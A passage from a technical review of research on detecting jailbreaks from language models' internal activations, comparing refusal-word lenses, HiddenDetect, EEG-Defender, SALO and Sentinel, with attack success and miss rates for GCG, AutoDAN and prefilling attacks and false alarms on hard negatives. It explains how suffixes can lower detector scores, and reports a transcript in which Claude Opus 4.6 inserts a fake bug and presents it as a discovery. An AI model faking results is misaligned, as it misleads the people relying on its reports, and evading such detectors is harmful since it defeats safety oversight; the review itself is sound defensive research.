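The rule stopped none of the 41 successful multi-turn attacks. In each one, refusal words must therefore have led at least once in the first five tokens, yet the model still gave a harmful answer. This is not strong evidence of a refusal signal during successful jailbreaks, because a negative margin doesn't reliably indicate refusal. Harmless requests in the GCG format also had a negative average margin in three of the four models.

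The rule can greatly reduce the attack success rate without reliably distinguishing successful attacks from failed ones. It cut the number of successful GCG attacks on Qwen from 46 to 5, even though the margin barely separated successes from failures among those attacks. It must therefore have stopped most of the failed attempts as well.

The study reports no false alarms on harmless requests without attack text, though it does not give the number tested. On 720 harmless requests placed in the attack formats, however, the rule wrongly stopped 46.0% of the answers. A stricter version, which also required a low margin before the answer began, reduced this rate to 12.6% but lowered ASR by only 17.1 percentage points instead of 26.5. Nearly all the remaining false alarms were on Mistral, where the rate was still 44.4%.

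The result for plain requests is also puzzling. The rule stops answers in which refusal words don't take the lead, so one would expect it to stop ordinary helpful answers too. Perhaps the margin often dips below zero in ordinary prose for reasons unrelated to refusal. In that case, the rule may be detecting the unusual openings that an attack format produces.

Two of the researchers checked 240 answers by hand to test the success labels, and classified 108 as ambiguous or partly harmful. Llama Guard's labels matched theirs on 102 of the 132 clear cases. The sample deliberately included many answers that the automatic judges had labeled differently from one another, so the error rate over all 720 attempts is probably lower.

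An outside auditor could not easily apply the rule to a commercial model either. Some commercial interfaces return only the most likely tokens at each step. In a test on Llama, only 2% to 3% of the listed refusal tokens were among the 20 most likely tokens.

### Reasoning models that begin with "Okay"

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and they seldom open with an apology even when they refuse. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared three reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families. The reasoning models were versions of Llama 8B, Qwen 7B and Qwen 14B that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 model. The main analysis used harmful requests with no jailbreak.

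The researchers found the attention heads that contribute most to refusals in the chat models and switched them off. They used the resulting changes in the residual stream to derive a refusal direction for each layer. While the models processed the request, the readings along these directions were partly similar in the chat and reasoning models. At the first generated token, the reading stayed high in the chat models but fell sharply in the reasoning models.

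Across 100 harmful requests, the gap between the two widened at that token by 189% of the average size of the readings for Llama 8B, 100% for Qwen 14B and only 20% for Qwen 7B. The Llama-based model also showed a noticeable drop on harmless inputs, so the drop is not specific to harmful requests.

They then used the logit lens to follow the ranks of "Sorry" and "I", which open the chat models' refusals, and of "Okay" and "Alright". They separated the answers in which the model eventually refused from those that gave harmful instructions. In both groups, the affirmative words rose towards the top in the deep layers, while the refusal words sank. After the last layer, "Okay" had a probability of 55% and "Alright" 45%.

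In these models, "Okay" marks the start of the reasoning, not a decision to comply. A monitor that checked the deep layers for refusal words at the first token would find few whether the model went on to refuse or to give a harmful answer, so it could not distinguish the two. A rule that stops every answer without early refusal words could also block safe refusals and ordinary help. A monitor would have to read the request before the answer starts or follow the reasoning beyond its opening words to tell these outcomes apart.

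The choice of "Okay" over "Sorry" seems to come mainly from the instruction to do something. The researchers estimated how much each word of the request contributed to this choice. In the reasoning models, the peak contribution of formatting tokens and instruction words such as "Write" was about 3.3 to 3.5 times that of the harmful words. For the chat models, the researchers instead measured contributions to "Sorry" over "Okay", and the ratio was 1.9 to 2.2.

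The first token influences what follows. Forcing the reasoning to begin with the word "Safety" lowered the attack success rate on plain harmful requests from 37.4% to 4.5% for the Llama-based model and from 49.2% to 20.1% for the 7B Qwen model. Adding the refusal direction at the first token alone lowered the rates to 7.4% and 15.0%. The word "Safety" also gives the reasoning a topic, so its effect may not come from restoring the refusal signal.

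The researchers also trained a special token for this position. In the Llama-based model, it reduced the attack success rate on plain AdvBench requests from 35.0% to 0.6%, but on GCG attacks only from 62.0% to 25.3%. Yang, Yu and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks often act earlier, by interfering with the model's recognition of harm. Their account of the first token may therefore explain failures on plain requests better than successful jailbreaks.

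### Reactions that the model does not voice

An objection can stay in the middle layers without appearing in the output scores or the text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports some possible examples from J-lens experiments on Anthropic's Claude models. Those experiments didn't use harmful requests or jailbreaks, so the evidence is only illustrative here.

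Some of the reactions appear while the model is still reading the user's message. In one example, the user has taken either 1,000 mg of Tylenol, a standard dose, or 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, and says that the pain is gone. The researchers read the vector at the word "is". In a fully trained Claude model, it gave "safe" and "maximum" for the standard dose, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the overdose. In the base version, it gave words such as "pain" and "now" for both doses. The trained model had apparently detected the danger well before it began to answer, but these are harm tokens, and the user had not asked for anything it should refuse.

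"Sorry" can also appear early without a refusal. In nine prompts, the user mentioned a bereavement in passing while asking for practical help. The researchers tracked "sorry", "loss", "grief" and "sympathy", and found such words at or near the top of the J-lens readings during the user's message, more so in the trained model than in the base model. A monitor that searched these readings for "sorry" could mistake condolences for a refusal.

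The closest parallel to a jailbreak is a test in which the model's answer is forced. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no accepted right answer, such as better animal welfare or lower food costs. They then forced its answer to begin with the option it had not preferred. Right after this forced text, the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-lens. It was much weaker in the base model, and when the forced text stated the preferred option or a factual error.

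The objection almost never appeared in the model's output. In 88% of cases the model argued for the forced option, and in 11% it ended its turn. In the one remaining case it backtracked, but only to write that it had no preferences. By contrast, the model corrected itself or stopped in nearly every case when the forced text contained a factual error or attributed an obviously wrong preference to a third person.

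An internal objection can therefore be present even when the model gives the opposite answer. However, "BUT" is not a refusal token, and a mild preference about food prices may behave differently from a trained refusal. The reading also comes from just after a short forced choice. The objection might fade over a longer forced text, as the refusal signal did in the *J-Anchor* tests.

Some signals can still appear late in a conversation. The researchers had Sonnet 4.5 play 40 characters and gave it 12 conversations of roughly 1,000 to 8,000 tokens in which the assistant gradually drifted out of character. "Disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly at the token that opens the assistant's turn, but not when the model was speaking as Claude. In jailbreaks that use fiction, such words might indicate role-play but not whether the request is harmful.

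In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 had failed to find a bug in some software and decided to insert a fake one and present it as a discovery. The J-lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" at "add", before the model had written any word suggesting deception. "Fake" remained prominent while the model wavered between going ahead with the fake bug and making another honest attempt.

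## Detectors built on the internal refusal signal

To catch jailbreaks with such readings, an operator has to reduce them to one score per request and choose a cut-off. The score can come from decoded words or from a classifier trained on the raw vectors. Both kinds of detector separate harmful requests from harmless ones fairly well in published tests. It is less clear how many successful jailbreaks they catch, because most of the tests also count failed attacks.

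### HiddenDetect

*HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) came closest to a search for hidden refusal words. Its detector is designed for models that accept images as well as text, but it also works on text alone.

They started a list with the words the models used most often when refusing, such as "sorry". They then applied the unembedding to each layer's vector at the last prompt position, looked at the five highest-ranked tokens, and added any new words related to refusal to the list. They repeated this until they found few new words.

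The final list has 20 tokens, and only about a third are refusal tokens, such as "sorry", "unfortunately" and "sadly". Most of the others are harm tokens, such as "illegal", "dangerous" and "criminal". A few, such as "Subject" and "contrary", are hard to place in either group. The list omits "cannot" and "unable", although the researchers mention both as frequent refusal tokens. The detector therefore measures harm words at least as much as refusal words.

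The list becomes a vector r with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, which is 1 for the 20 listed tokens and 0 for the rest. The score of layer l is the cosine similarity between r and the layer's logits:

Fₗ = cos(W_U hₗ, r) = (sum of the listed tokens' logits) / (√20 × length of W_U hₗ)

Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens, "sorry", "illegal", "Sure" and "the", and the list contains the first two. If their logits are (2, 2, 0, 1), the logit vector has length 3 and the score is 4 / (√2 × 3) = 0.94. With logits of (0, 1, 2, 2), the length is again 3 but the score is 0.24. Real scores are far smaller because 20 tokens are a tiny part of the vocabulary. In the paper's illustration, none exceeds 0.02.

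To choose the layers, Jiang and colleagues compared the average scores of six harmful and six harmless prompts, some of which included images. They found the first and last layers where the gap between the two averages was wider than at the model's final layer, and kept those two layers and all the layers between them. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, which is built on Vicuna-7B, these were layers 16 to 29.

The detector then calculates the area under the curve of scores across these layers by averaging each pair of neighbouring scores and adding the averages. For example, scores of 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020 give 0.0125 + 0.0175 = 0.030. The detector flags the request if the total exceeds the cut-off.

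The detector's performance depends a good deal on which layers it uses. In one comparison on text attacks, the AUROC was 0.925 with the selected layers, 0.861 with all layers and 0.630 with only the unselected layers. The selected layers also appear to influence refusals. When the researchers multiplied these layers' weights by 1.1, LLaVA went from refusing 33 to refusing 47 of the harmless requests in a set chosen for its alarming vocabulary.

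The two text-only test sets were XSTest and FigTxt. XSTest contains 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones, many of them worded like harmful requests. FigTxt contains text versions of requests from an image-based jailbreak, along with 300 harmless questions. The table gives the AUROC on each set, with GradSafe for comparison. GradSafe detects harmful prompts from the gradients the model produces when a prompt is paired with a compliant reply.

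| Model | XSTest, HiddenDetect | XSTest, GradSafe | FigTxt, HiddenDetect | FigTxt, GradSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.868 | 0.714 | 0.976 | 0.831 |
| CogVLM | 0.834 | 0.678 | 0.962 | 0.809 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.762 | 0.617 | 0.866 | 0.762 |

Half of the harmless questions in FigTxt use the same step-by-step format as the attacks, so a detector that merely recognised the format would flag them too. Many studies lack this control. None of the harmful prompts in XSTest is disguised, so that result is about plain requests.

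Neither test separates successful attacks from those the model refused, and other measurements by Jiang and colleagues suggest that this could matter. Jailbreak prompts produced lower scores than direct requests in the early and middle layers, and their scores peaked later. Attacks with later peaks succeeded more often. The detector adds up these scores, so its total may be lowest for the attacks most likely to succeed.

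### An earlier detector based on refused requests

In August 2024, Zhao, Dou and Huang proposed *EEG-Defender*, a detector that compares vectors without decoding any words. From ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, they took the harmless prompts and the harmful ones that the model had refused, and averaged each group's vectors in each layer. Each layer in which a new prompt's vector is closer to the refused average, measured by cosine distance, counts as one vote for "harmful". The detector refuses the request if there are too many votes in the first three quarters of the layers, with a limit of 12 for Vicuna-7B and 11 for Llama-2-7B.

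In tests on 750 prompts from ten attacks, the defence cut the average attack success rate (ASR) from 87.3% to 8.4% on Vicuna and from 27.1% to 5.7% on Llama 2. It also made Vicuna somewhat less helpful, lowering the share of harmless prompts the model answered from 95.7% to 89.0%. On Llama 2 the share fell only from 94.3% to 92.3%.

Because the detector can only add refusals, the relative fall in the success rate is the share of successful attacks it caught. On Vicuna, the average success rate fell from 87.3% to 8.4%, so the detector caught about 90% of successful attacks. On Llama 2, it caught about 79% on average, but it missed nearly half of the successful PAIR attacks, whose success rate fell from 90% to 40%. These figures count any meaningful answer that isn't a refusal as a success, so some of the answers may not have been harmful.

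Zhao, Dou and Huang also tested single layers on jailbreak prompts that the models had failed to refuse. Their classifiers labelled more than 80% of these prompts as harmful in layers up to the twelfth, but were less accurate in later layers. He et al. found nearly the opposite in the early layers, perhaps because they matched their harmful and harmless training requests by subject. The harmful and harmless chats in ToxicChat also differ in topic and style, so a classifier trained on them could detect a jailbreak by its style alone.

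### Tracing where a refusal begins

HiddenDetect reads the model at the last prompt position. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strongest refusal signal lies earlier in the prompt, where some attacks cannot reach it. The paper locates this signal by activation patching, which it calls causal tracing.

The researchers took pairs of prompts that differ in one key word, such as "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?". While Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct processed the cake question, they replaced its vectors at one token position, in three consecutive layers, with the vectors from the bomb question. They tried every position and layer and recorded where the replacement made the model refuse the cake question. They counted only full refusals, because some replacements made the model begin with "I'm" but continue with "happy".

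| Patched position | Effect on the cake question |
|---|---|
| "How to make a" | None, because the vectors are identical in both runs |
| The harmful word | Refusals from the early layers onwards |
| The token right after it | None in early layers, a peak in middle layers |
| The tokens after that | Weaker |
| Last prompt position | Partial recovery, below the peak |

The average across 40 such pairs, aligned on the harmful word, followed the same pattern. The effective layers also became deeper as the patch moved towards the end of the prompt. Hu and colleagues call this pattern the refusal trajectory.

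A larger test with 160 pairs compared patching at the token after the harmful word with patching at the last token. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, patching one position in three layers caused refusals in over 60% of cases at the earlier token and about 30% at the last one. With six-token patches, patching the end of the prompt caused slightly more refusals, but the prompts were so short that this patch also covered the positions just after the harmful word.

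The experiment shows that the vectors after the harmful word are enough to cause a refusal, but not that the model is already disposed to refuse at that point. Patching a whole vector also carries over the topic, and the later layers and positions may build a refusal from the topic, as they would for an ordinary question about bombs. Tests that separate harm from refusal suggest that vectors group by harm at the end of the request and by refusal at the last prompt position. If so, the "refusal trajectory" could mostly represent harm, which later computation turns into a refusal.

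All the tracing used plain harmful requests, so the claim that the pattern survives a jailbreak is inferred from how attention works and from the detector's performance.

### Attacks that cannot change earlier positions

Attention never brings in information from later tokens, so adding a suffix after "How to make a bomb?" doesn't change any vector within the question. The suffix can affect only its own positions and later ones, including the last prompt position. Hu and colleagues conclude that such an attack can suppress the final refusal but cannot erase what the model computed while processing the request.

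This is mathematically guaranteed for GCG as long as the request comes first and the attacker does not change its wording. It also holds for prefilling, where the forced opening comes after the entire prompt. A detector that reads only the prompt therefore catches a prefilling attack whenever it would have caught the plain request.

The argument does not cover AutoDAN, PAIR, DeepInception or any other attack that rewrites the request or puts text before it, because these changes can alter every vector in the request. If a detector catches these attacks, it is because the request still triggers the model's internal refusal signal, and only tests can show how often that happens.

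Even for suffixes, the guarantee covers the vectors, not a detector's score. A detector that combines information from all positions also uses the suffix positions, which can add evidence that the request is harmless.

### How SALO works

Hu and colleagues built a detector called SALO (Sparse Activation Localization Operator). It takes as input the raw vectors at all token positions in a range of middle layers, which were layers 10 to 20 for Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B and layers 5 to 15 for Llama-3.1-8B. It does not decode words or measure a refusal direction.

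Small filters slide over this block. Each covers three neighbouring layers and two, three or five neighbouring tokens, and responds to a learned pattern. SALO keeps only each filter's strongest response in the block (max pooling), and a final layer turns these maxima into a probability that the request is harmful. The detector has fewer than 20 million parameters.

Max pooling suits a signal that appears in only a few places. If a filter's responses at five positions are 0, 0, 4, 0 and 0, the maximum is 4 and the average is 0.8. Adding tokens with a response of 0 lowers the average but leaves the maximum unchanged.

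A suffix can still lower the score, because some filters may respond to signs that a request is harmless. Suppose the score is 2a − 1.5b, where a is the maximum response of a filter for harm and b is the maximum response of a filter for ordinary text. A request with a = 1 and b = 0.2 scores 1.7. If a token in the suffix raises b to 1.2, the score drops to 0.2, even though no vector in the request has changed.

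The researchers trained SALO on about 5,500 prompts from two public safety datasets, ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF. They removed prompts marked as jailbreaks and any longer than 400 tokens, so SALO did not learn from the attacks used to test it. They trained it to predict whether a prompt was harmful rather than whether the model would refuse. SALO may therefore rely on whatever distinguishes harmful prompts in the middle layers, even though the signal is named for refusal.

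### SALO against a linear probe

Hu and colleagues set each detector's cut-off so that it flagged 10% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, and used the same cut-off for all the attacks. They took the harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set. The table gives the share of prompts that each detector flagged, listing the linear probe's figure before SALO's.

| Model | Plain harmful request | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN |
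|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0%, 99.0% | 96.5%, 99.4% | 82.9%, 88.3% | 99.2%, 98.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 98.7%, 99.0% | 68.1%, 99.4% | 71.0%, 96.5% | 32.0%, 98.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.4%, 98.3% | 87.3%, 98.8% | 64.2%, 85.4% | 98.8%, 100.0% |

SALO did at least as well as the probe in almost every comparison, and much better on Mistral. But it was no better overall at separating harmful plain prompts from harmless ones. On XSTest, its AUROC was 0.946 against the probe's 0.930 for Qwen, 0.932 against 0.970 for Mistral, and 0.948 against 0.949 for Llama.

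According to the paper's text, SALO outperforms the linear probe on GCG attacks by up to 75% on Mistral, but in the paper's table the detection rate rises only from 71.0% to 96.5%, a gain of 25.5 percentage points, or 36% in relative terms. The table's largest gain over the probe is 66.8 points, for AutoDAN on Mistral.

The argument about earlier positions does not fully account for the GCG results. The suffix leaves the vectors in the request unchanged, yet detection falls from 98.3% to 85.4% on Llama and from 99.0% to 88.3% on Qwen, so the suffix must lower SALO's score for some requests through its own positions or later ones. A perplexity filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, is much simpler than SALO and does better on GCG. It caught every GCG prompt on all three models because the suffixes are garbled, but it caught hardly any plain requests and,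 on Mistral, no AutoDAN prompts.

In Hu and colleagues' comparison, GradSafe's AUROC on XSTest was between 0.942 and 0.984, much higher than the 0.617 to 0.714 it scored in the HiddenDetect tests, where Jiang and colleagues ran it on their three models. HiddenDetect's lead over GradSafe may therefore depend on the models and would need retesting on current text-only ones. Hu and colleagues mention HiddenDetect but did not include it in their comparison.

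They did test two simpler detectors based on the difference between the average harmful and harmless vectors. One used only the last token and flagged 0.4% of GCG prompts on Llama and none on Qwen. This supports their claim that GCG suppresses the signal at the end of the prompt, but the detector was already weak without an attack. It flagged only 13.3% of plain harmful requests on Llama and 50.4% on Qwen.

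The other averaged the vectors over all positions. It flagged every GCG, prefilling and AutoDAN prompt on both models, but its AUROC on XSTest was below 0.49, no better than guessing. So a detector can catch every attack without being able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, perhaps by reacting to the length or format of the prompt. SALO's AUROC shows that it can tell them apart, at least to some extent. But the tests included no harmless requests in the AutoDAN format, so it is unclear how much of SALO's 98.8% to 100% detection rate on that attack comes from the format.

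### What the trajectory contributes

If the signal's path across layers and tokens matters, a detector that processes each point separately should do worse. Hu and colleagues trained such a version on Llama, with filters that cover one layer and one token at a time.

| Version of SALO on Llama-3.1-8B | XSTest AUROC | Plain harmful request | GCG | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.948 | 98.3% | 85.4% | 100.0% |
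| Single points only | 0.953 | 99.0% | 80.0% | 98.0% |
| Average instead of maximum | 0.902 | 92.7% | 75.4% | 0.0% |

The single-point version of SALO scores only about five points lower on GCG than the full version, still almost 16 points above the linear probe, and does slightly better on plain requests. Most of SALO's advantage therefore doesn't depend on tracking a trajectory. Taking the maximum over positions seems to matter more, since the detector caught no AutoDAN attacks when an average replaced it.

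The exact range of layers was not critical either. Shifting it by two layers on Qwen changed GCG detection by less than three points. Narrowing the range to layers 10 to 15 lowered the XSTest AUROC from 0.946 to 0.860.

### How many successful attacks SALO catches

SALO's detection rates cover all attack prompts, including those the model refused anyway, but an operator cares most about the attacks that worked. The table by Hu and colleagues also gives each attack's success rate without a defence, so readers can calculate a worst case for those.

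Let a be the share of prompts that succeed and m the share that the detector misses. In the worst case, as many of the misses as possible are successful attacks. The detection rate among successes is then at least

1 − m/a if m is smaller than a, and 0 otherwise.

On Llama, GCG succeeds on 11.7% of prompts and SALO misses 14.6%. These percentages fit a test set of 520 requests, the size of AdvBench, which would mean 61 successes and 76 misses. If the two figures refer to the same prompts, SALO could be missing every successful GCG attack on Llama. On Qwen, GCG succeeds on 28.8% and SALO misses 11.7%, so SALO could be detecting as few as 59% of the successful attacks (1 − 11.7 / 28.8).

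The same calculation gives much stronger guarantees for the other attacks:

| Model | Prefilling, at least | GCG, at least | AutoDAN, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 59% | 97% |
| Mistral-7B | 99% | 94% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 0% | 100% |

The weak results on GCG come mainly from the attack's low success rate on Qwen and Llama. When few attacks succeed, a detector that misses only a small number of attacks could still miss most of the successful ones.

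The true rates are probably well above these minimums. If misses were equally common among successful and failed attacks, SALO would catch about 85% of the successes on Llama. But misses may well be more common among successful attacks, because a suffix that makes a request look harmless could make the model more likely to answer it and less likely to trigger the detector.

One small result suggests a better outcome. Hu and colleagues ran ordinary GCG on 70 requests to Qwen, for comparison with suffixes optimised to evade SALO, and checked the answers by hand. The attack succeeded on 18 requests, and SALO detected 17 of those (94%). With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to nearly 100%. SALO flagged 98.6% of all prompts in this test, compared with 88.3% in the main one, so these suffixes were probably easier to detect. Publishing the attack's outcome and SALO's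 output for each prompt would settle the question without new experiments.

### Sentinel, a set of trained probes

Sentinel, a detector presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, combines probes from several layers. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues tested it on seven open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, a range that extends well beyond most of this research. They report that single-layer probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with up to 99% accuracy before the model wrote anything. They also report that Sentinel, which has fewer than 5 million parameters, stayed above 94% accuracy under attack and missed half as many harmful prompts as the models' own refusals did.

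The training data make it doubtful that Sentinel detects a refusal signal. Liu and colleagues' *USENIX Security ’26 Artifact Appendix* (2026), a guide to reproducing the results, describes a training set of 1,000 captions from a collection of sexually explicit and other unsafe material and 1,000 descriptions of home scenes written by GPT-4o. A probe could separate the two sets by topic or author. Three of the four test sets in the guide, I2P, SneakyPrompt and MMA, come from research on image generators. Their prompts describe pictures that a generator should not produce, unlike the jailbreaks used to get instructions from a chat model.

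The guide's expected accuracy for Qwen3-4B is about 93% on SneakyPrompt and 89% on I2P, so the 94% figure does not hold for every model and test set. Accuracy also depends on the proportion of harmful prompts. If 90% of a test set is harmful, a detector that flags everything is 90% accurate.

Liu and colleagues found that disguising a prompt changed the vectors most in the early and late layers and left the middle layers relatively stable. This supports monitoring the middle layers, but larger changes also went together with more successful attacks, so the attacks most important to detect may be the ones that disturb the vectors most.

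### What it costs to monitor a model with a lens

Reading words from a layer means calculating a logit for every token in the vocabulary, which is expensive if an operator does it at every token. Processing one token takes about 24Ld² arithmetic operations in a typical transformer with L layers and vectors of length d. A J-lens reading takes 2d² operations to apply the Jacobian and 2dV to unembed the result into a vocabulary of V tokens. As a share of the model's own work, one reading costs

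(2d² + 2dV) / 24Ld² = (d + V) / 12Ld

For the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B (d = 4,096, L = 32 and V = 128,256), this comes to about 8% per layer. Monitoring ten layers at every token would add more than 80% to the computation. GPT-2 medium is much smaller but still has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so each layer adds 17%. Reading all 24 of its layers takes about four times as much computation as running the model.

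An operator who tracks only certain words can avoid nearly all of this computation. Before normalisation, a word's logit is the dot product of the layer's vector and a fixed direction, which the operator can calculate in advance. Each word then takes 2d operations per layer. Tracking 1,000 words in five layers of GPT-2 medium adds less than 2% to the computation. Tracking 20 refusal words in ten layers of the Llama model adds about 0.01%, although in practice most of the added time would be the fixed time needed to start each operation on the graphics processor.

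A monitor with a short word list should use the logits themselves, not a softmax over the listed words, because the softmax probabilities have to add up to one even when all the logits are low. If the list contains only "sorry" and "illegal", and a question about the weather gives them very low logits of −5 and −6, the softmax would still assign "sorry" a probability of 73%.

The J-lens also requires calculating its matrices once. For GPT-2 medium, this takes almost seven hours with 1,000 passages, or about 40 minutes with 100, on an Nvidia L4, a modest data-centre processor. The computation per passage grows with the number of parameters and the vector length, so a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B needs about 90 times as much per passage. A company that runs its own models can afford this.

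A detector such as HiddenDetect needs even less computation because it reads the prompt once, at one position, using the logit lens. Reading its 14 layers in LLaVA takes less than a third of the computation needed to process a single token, so saving computation is not a strong reason to prefer trained probes over words.

### Readable words or trained probes

The word score in HiddenDetect is closely related to a linear probe. The sum of the listed tokens' logits is

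Σ (wₜ · h) = (Σ wₜ) · h

where wₜ is the unembedding row of token t. Apart from dividing by the length of the logit vector, the method is therefore a linear probe whose weights come from adding up 20 rows of the unembedding. A trained probe can choose any weights, including these. With enough representative examples, it should do at least about as well at the same layer and position.

Looking only for refusal words loses information. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, a fixed word list predicted jailbreak success on Qwen much less well than a direction in the model's internal vectors did. Some successful attacks also leave no refusal word to find, as in the DeepInception example from He and colleagues. A probe may still recognise the request in these cases, but it may also fail.

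Scoring a fixed list of words has an advantage over training a detector when training examples are scarce or unrepresentative. HiddenDetect needs a word list, 12 example prompts and a cut-off, whereas SALO used about 5,500 labelled prompts. A trained probe can also learn features that disappear under a new attack. The linear probe on Mistral caught 98.7% of plain harmful requests but 32.0% of AutoDAN prompts. It is unknown whether a word score would have caught more of the AutoDAN prompts, because no published comparison appears to test both methods on the same text-only model, attacks and false positive rate.

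The other advantage of words is that a person can inspect an alarm. A reviewer who sees "illegal" and "dangerous" in the middle layers has some idea of why the detector flagged a request, and can remove a word that causes false alarms. Inspection is less useful when the alarm comes from "Subject" or "contrary", or when "sorry" reflects sympathy for the user.

On the present evidence, a trained detector such as SALO is the better choice for flagging requests, at least where labelled prompts are available. The operator could then decode the middle layers only for flagged requests, which would limit the extra computation and give the reviewer decoded words to read. Those words might not explain why a request was flagged, however, because a trained detector can respond to parts of the vector that do not correspond to any word.

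## Harmless requests that look harmful, and the number of false alarms

A nurse may ask what dose of a painkiller is deadly, a novelist may ask for help planning a murder scene, and an administrator may ask how to find weak points in a server. Researchers call these requests hard negatives because they are harmless but resemble harmful requests in wording or topic. They are the most likely source of false alarms for a detector that looks for harm or refusal words.

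Harm words may appear only because they name the topic. Jiang and colleagues' word list for HiddenDetect includes "deadly", "conspiracy" and "warning", which would also fit questions about poisoning, the murder of Julius Caesar or the side effects of a drug. A decoded word alone doesn't show whether it names a harmful method or only a recognised hazard, so Yang and colleagues used a judge in DANGERLENS. Their prompts were all harmful, but "phishing" could presumably also be decoded when an employee asks how to spot a phishing email.

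Refusal words can appear because the model is likely to refuse. The model Kwon tested refused 59% of harmless but alarming prompts and 8% of ordinary ones, although a probe for harm scored the alarming prompts at only 0.23.

Adding a single word to a harmless prompt can make a model refuse it. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) measured how far each of 71,583 words, when added to the end of a harmless prompt, pushed the vector just before the answer towards refusal in Qwen3.5-4B. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes had the strongest effect. Adding the ten strongest words to 20 other harmless prompts that the model almost never refused raised the refusal rate by 37 percentage points more than adding neutral words did. In nearly all of these refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request. A word's effect also depends on the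 prompt. "Bomb" ranked in the 97th percentile for its push towards refusal on harmless prompts that the model tended to refuse, but only in the 70th on prompts that it normally answered.

In eight models, replacing one word of a refused harmless prompt with a synonym lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 points. A detector can therefore measure the refusal signal correctly and still raise a false alarm, because the model itself reacted to the wording of a harmless request.

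### Why harmless wording becomes linked to refusal

Safety training pairs a refusal with the whole request, including its harmless parts. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested what a model learns from those parts. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from training requests and keep the rest. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally and securely.

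A version of Llama 3 with most of its refusals removed refused 3.6% of these rewritten requests. After training on harmful requests alone, it refused all of them. Adding harmless requests with helpful answers to the training lowered the refusal rate to 71.4%, and to 45.4% when GPT-4o reworded the test requests to be less like the originals. In a similarly trained Llama 2 model, the harmless requests it refused also had vectors closer to those of the rewritten requests than the harmless requests it answered did.

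These refusal rates are far higher than an ordinary assistant's. One of the retrained models refused 96% of grade-school maths problems, even though its training included about 22,000 ordinary harmless instructions. When Xue and colleagues replaced those instructions with 248 harmless requests modelled on the harmful ones, it refused only 1% of the maths problems. Its refusal rate on a set of hard negatives fell from 99.9% to 59.2%, but attacks succeeded slightly more often.

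Detectors have the same problem with easy examples. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful test sets from ordinary instructions. The probes were over 98% accurate on similar data. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions, but far fewer when GPT-4o also changed the phrasing. On the harmless prompts in XSTest, their false positive rate was 40% to 80%.

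Probes on the first, middle and last layers all did badly on harmful prompts from a test set not used in training, so reading a middle layer did not solve the problem.

Wang and colleagues' experiments don't establish their conclusion that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing, because the training data contained no hard negatives (harmless requests that look harmful) from which a probe could have learned the difference. The linear probe in the SALO tests, trained on other data, had an AUROC of 0.930 to 0.970 on XSTest. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' results, because a probe can rank hard negatives below most harmful requests and still flag many of the hard negatives if its cut-off was chosen on easy data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) measures false positives on hard negatives separately, so that a large number of easy prompts can't hide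 them.

### Entropy across the prompt

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, give a particularly clear example of what hard negatives can do to a good result. They used the logit lens at every token of the prompt, but instead of looking for particular words they calculated the entropy of the reading:

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v), summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary

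Entropy measures how widely the lens spreads probability across tokens. It is 0 if one token has all the probability, 0.69 if two tokens have 50% each and 1.39 if four have 25% each. Each layer gives one entropy value per prompt token, and the researchers measured whether these values tended to rise or fall along the prompt.

Their most successful measure was a monotonicity score, defined in the main text as the share of steps from one token to the next in which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. That direction was down for Llama and Qwen and up for Gemma. For example, if the entropies at five tokens are 4, 3, 3.5, 2 and 1, three of the four steps go down, so the score for Llama is 0.75.

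The appendix instead defines the score as total upward movement divided by total movement, so a low score indicates a falling trend. In the example, this gives 0.5 / 4 = 0.125. One of the published examples has a score of 0.297 and a strong downward trend, which fits this definition better.

The tests used three harmful datasets (AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT) and two harmless ones (UltraChat and the harmless part of WildJailbreak). The table gives the average AUROC over the six pairings of a harmful dataset with a harmless one, measured about 69% of the way through each model's layers. Kendall's τ is a rank correlation between entropy and token position.

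| Model | Monotonicity | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.941 | 0.798 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.941 | 0.752 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.759 | 0.796 |

The average entropy of the prompt was a less consistent predictor. On UltraChat and AdvBench, its AUROC was 0.889 for Qwen but 0.669 for Llama and 0.617 for Gemma. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the useful signal is in the trend and is concentrated in the middle layers.

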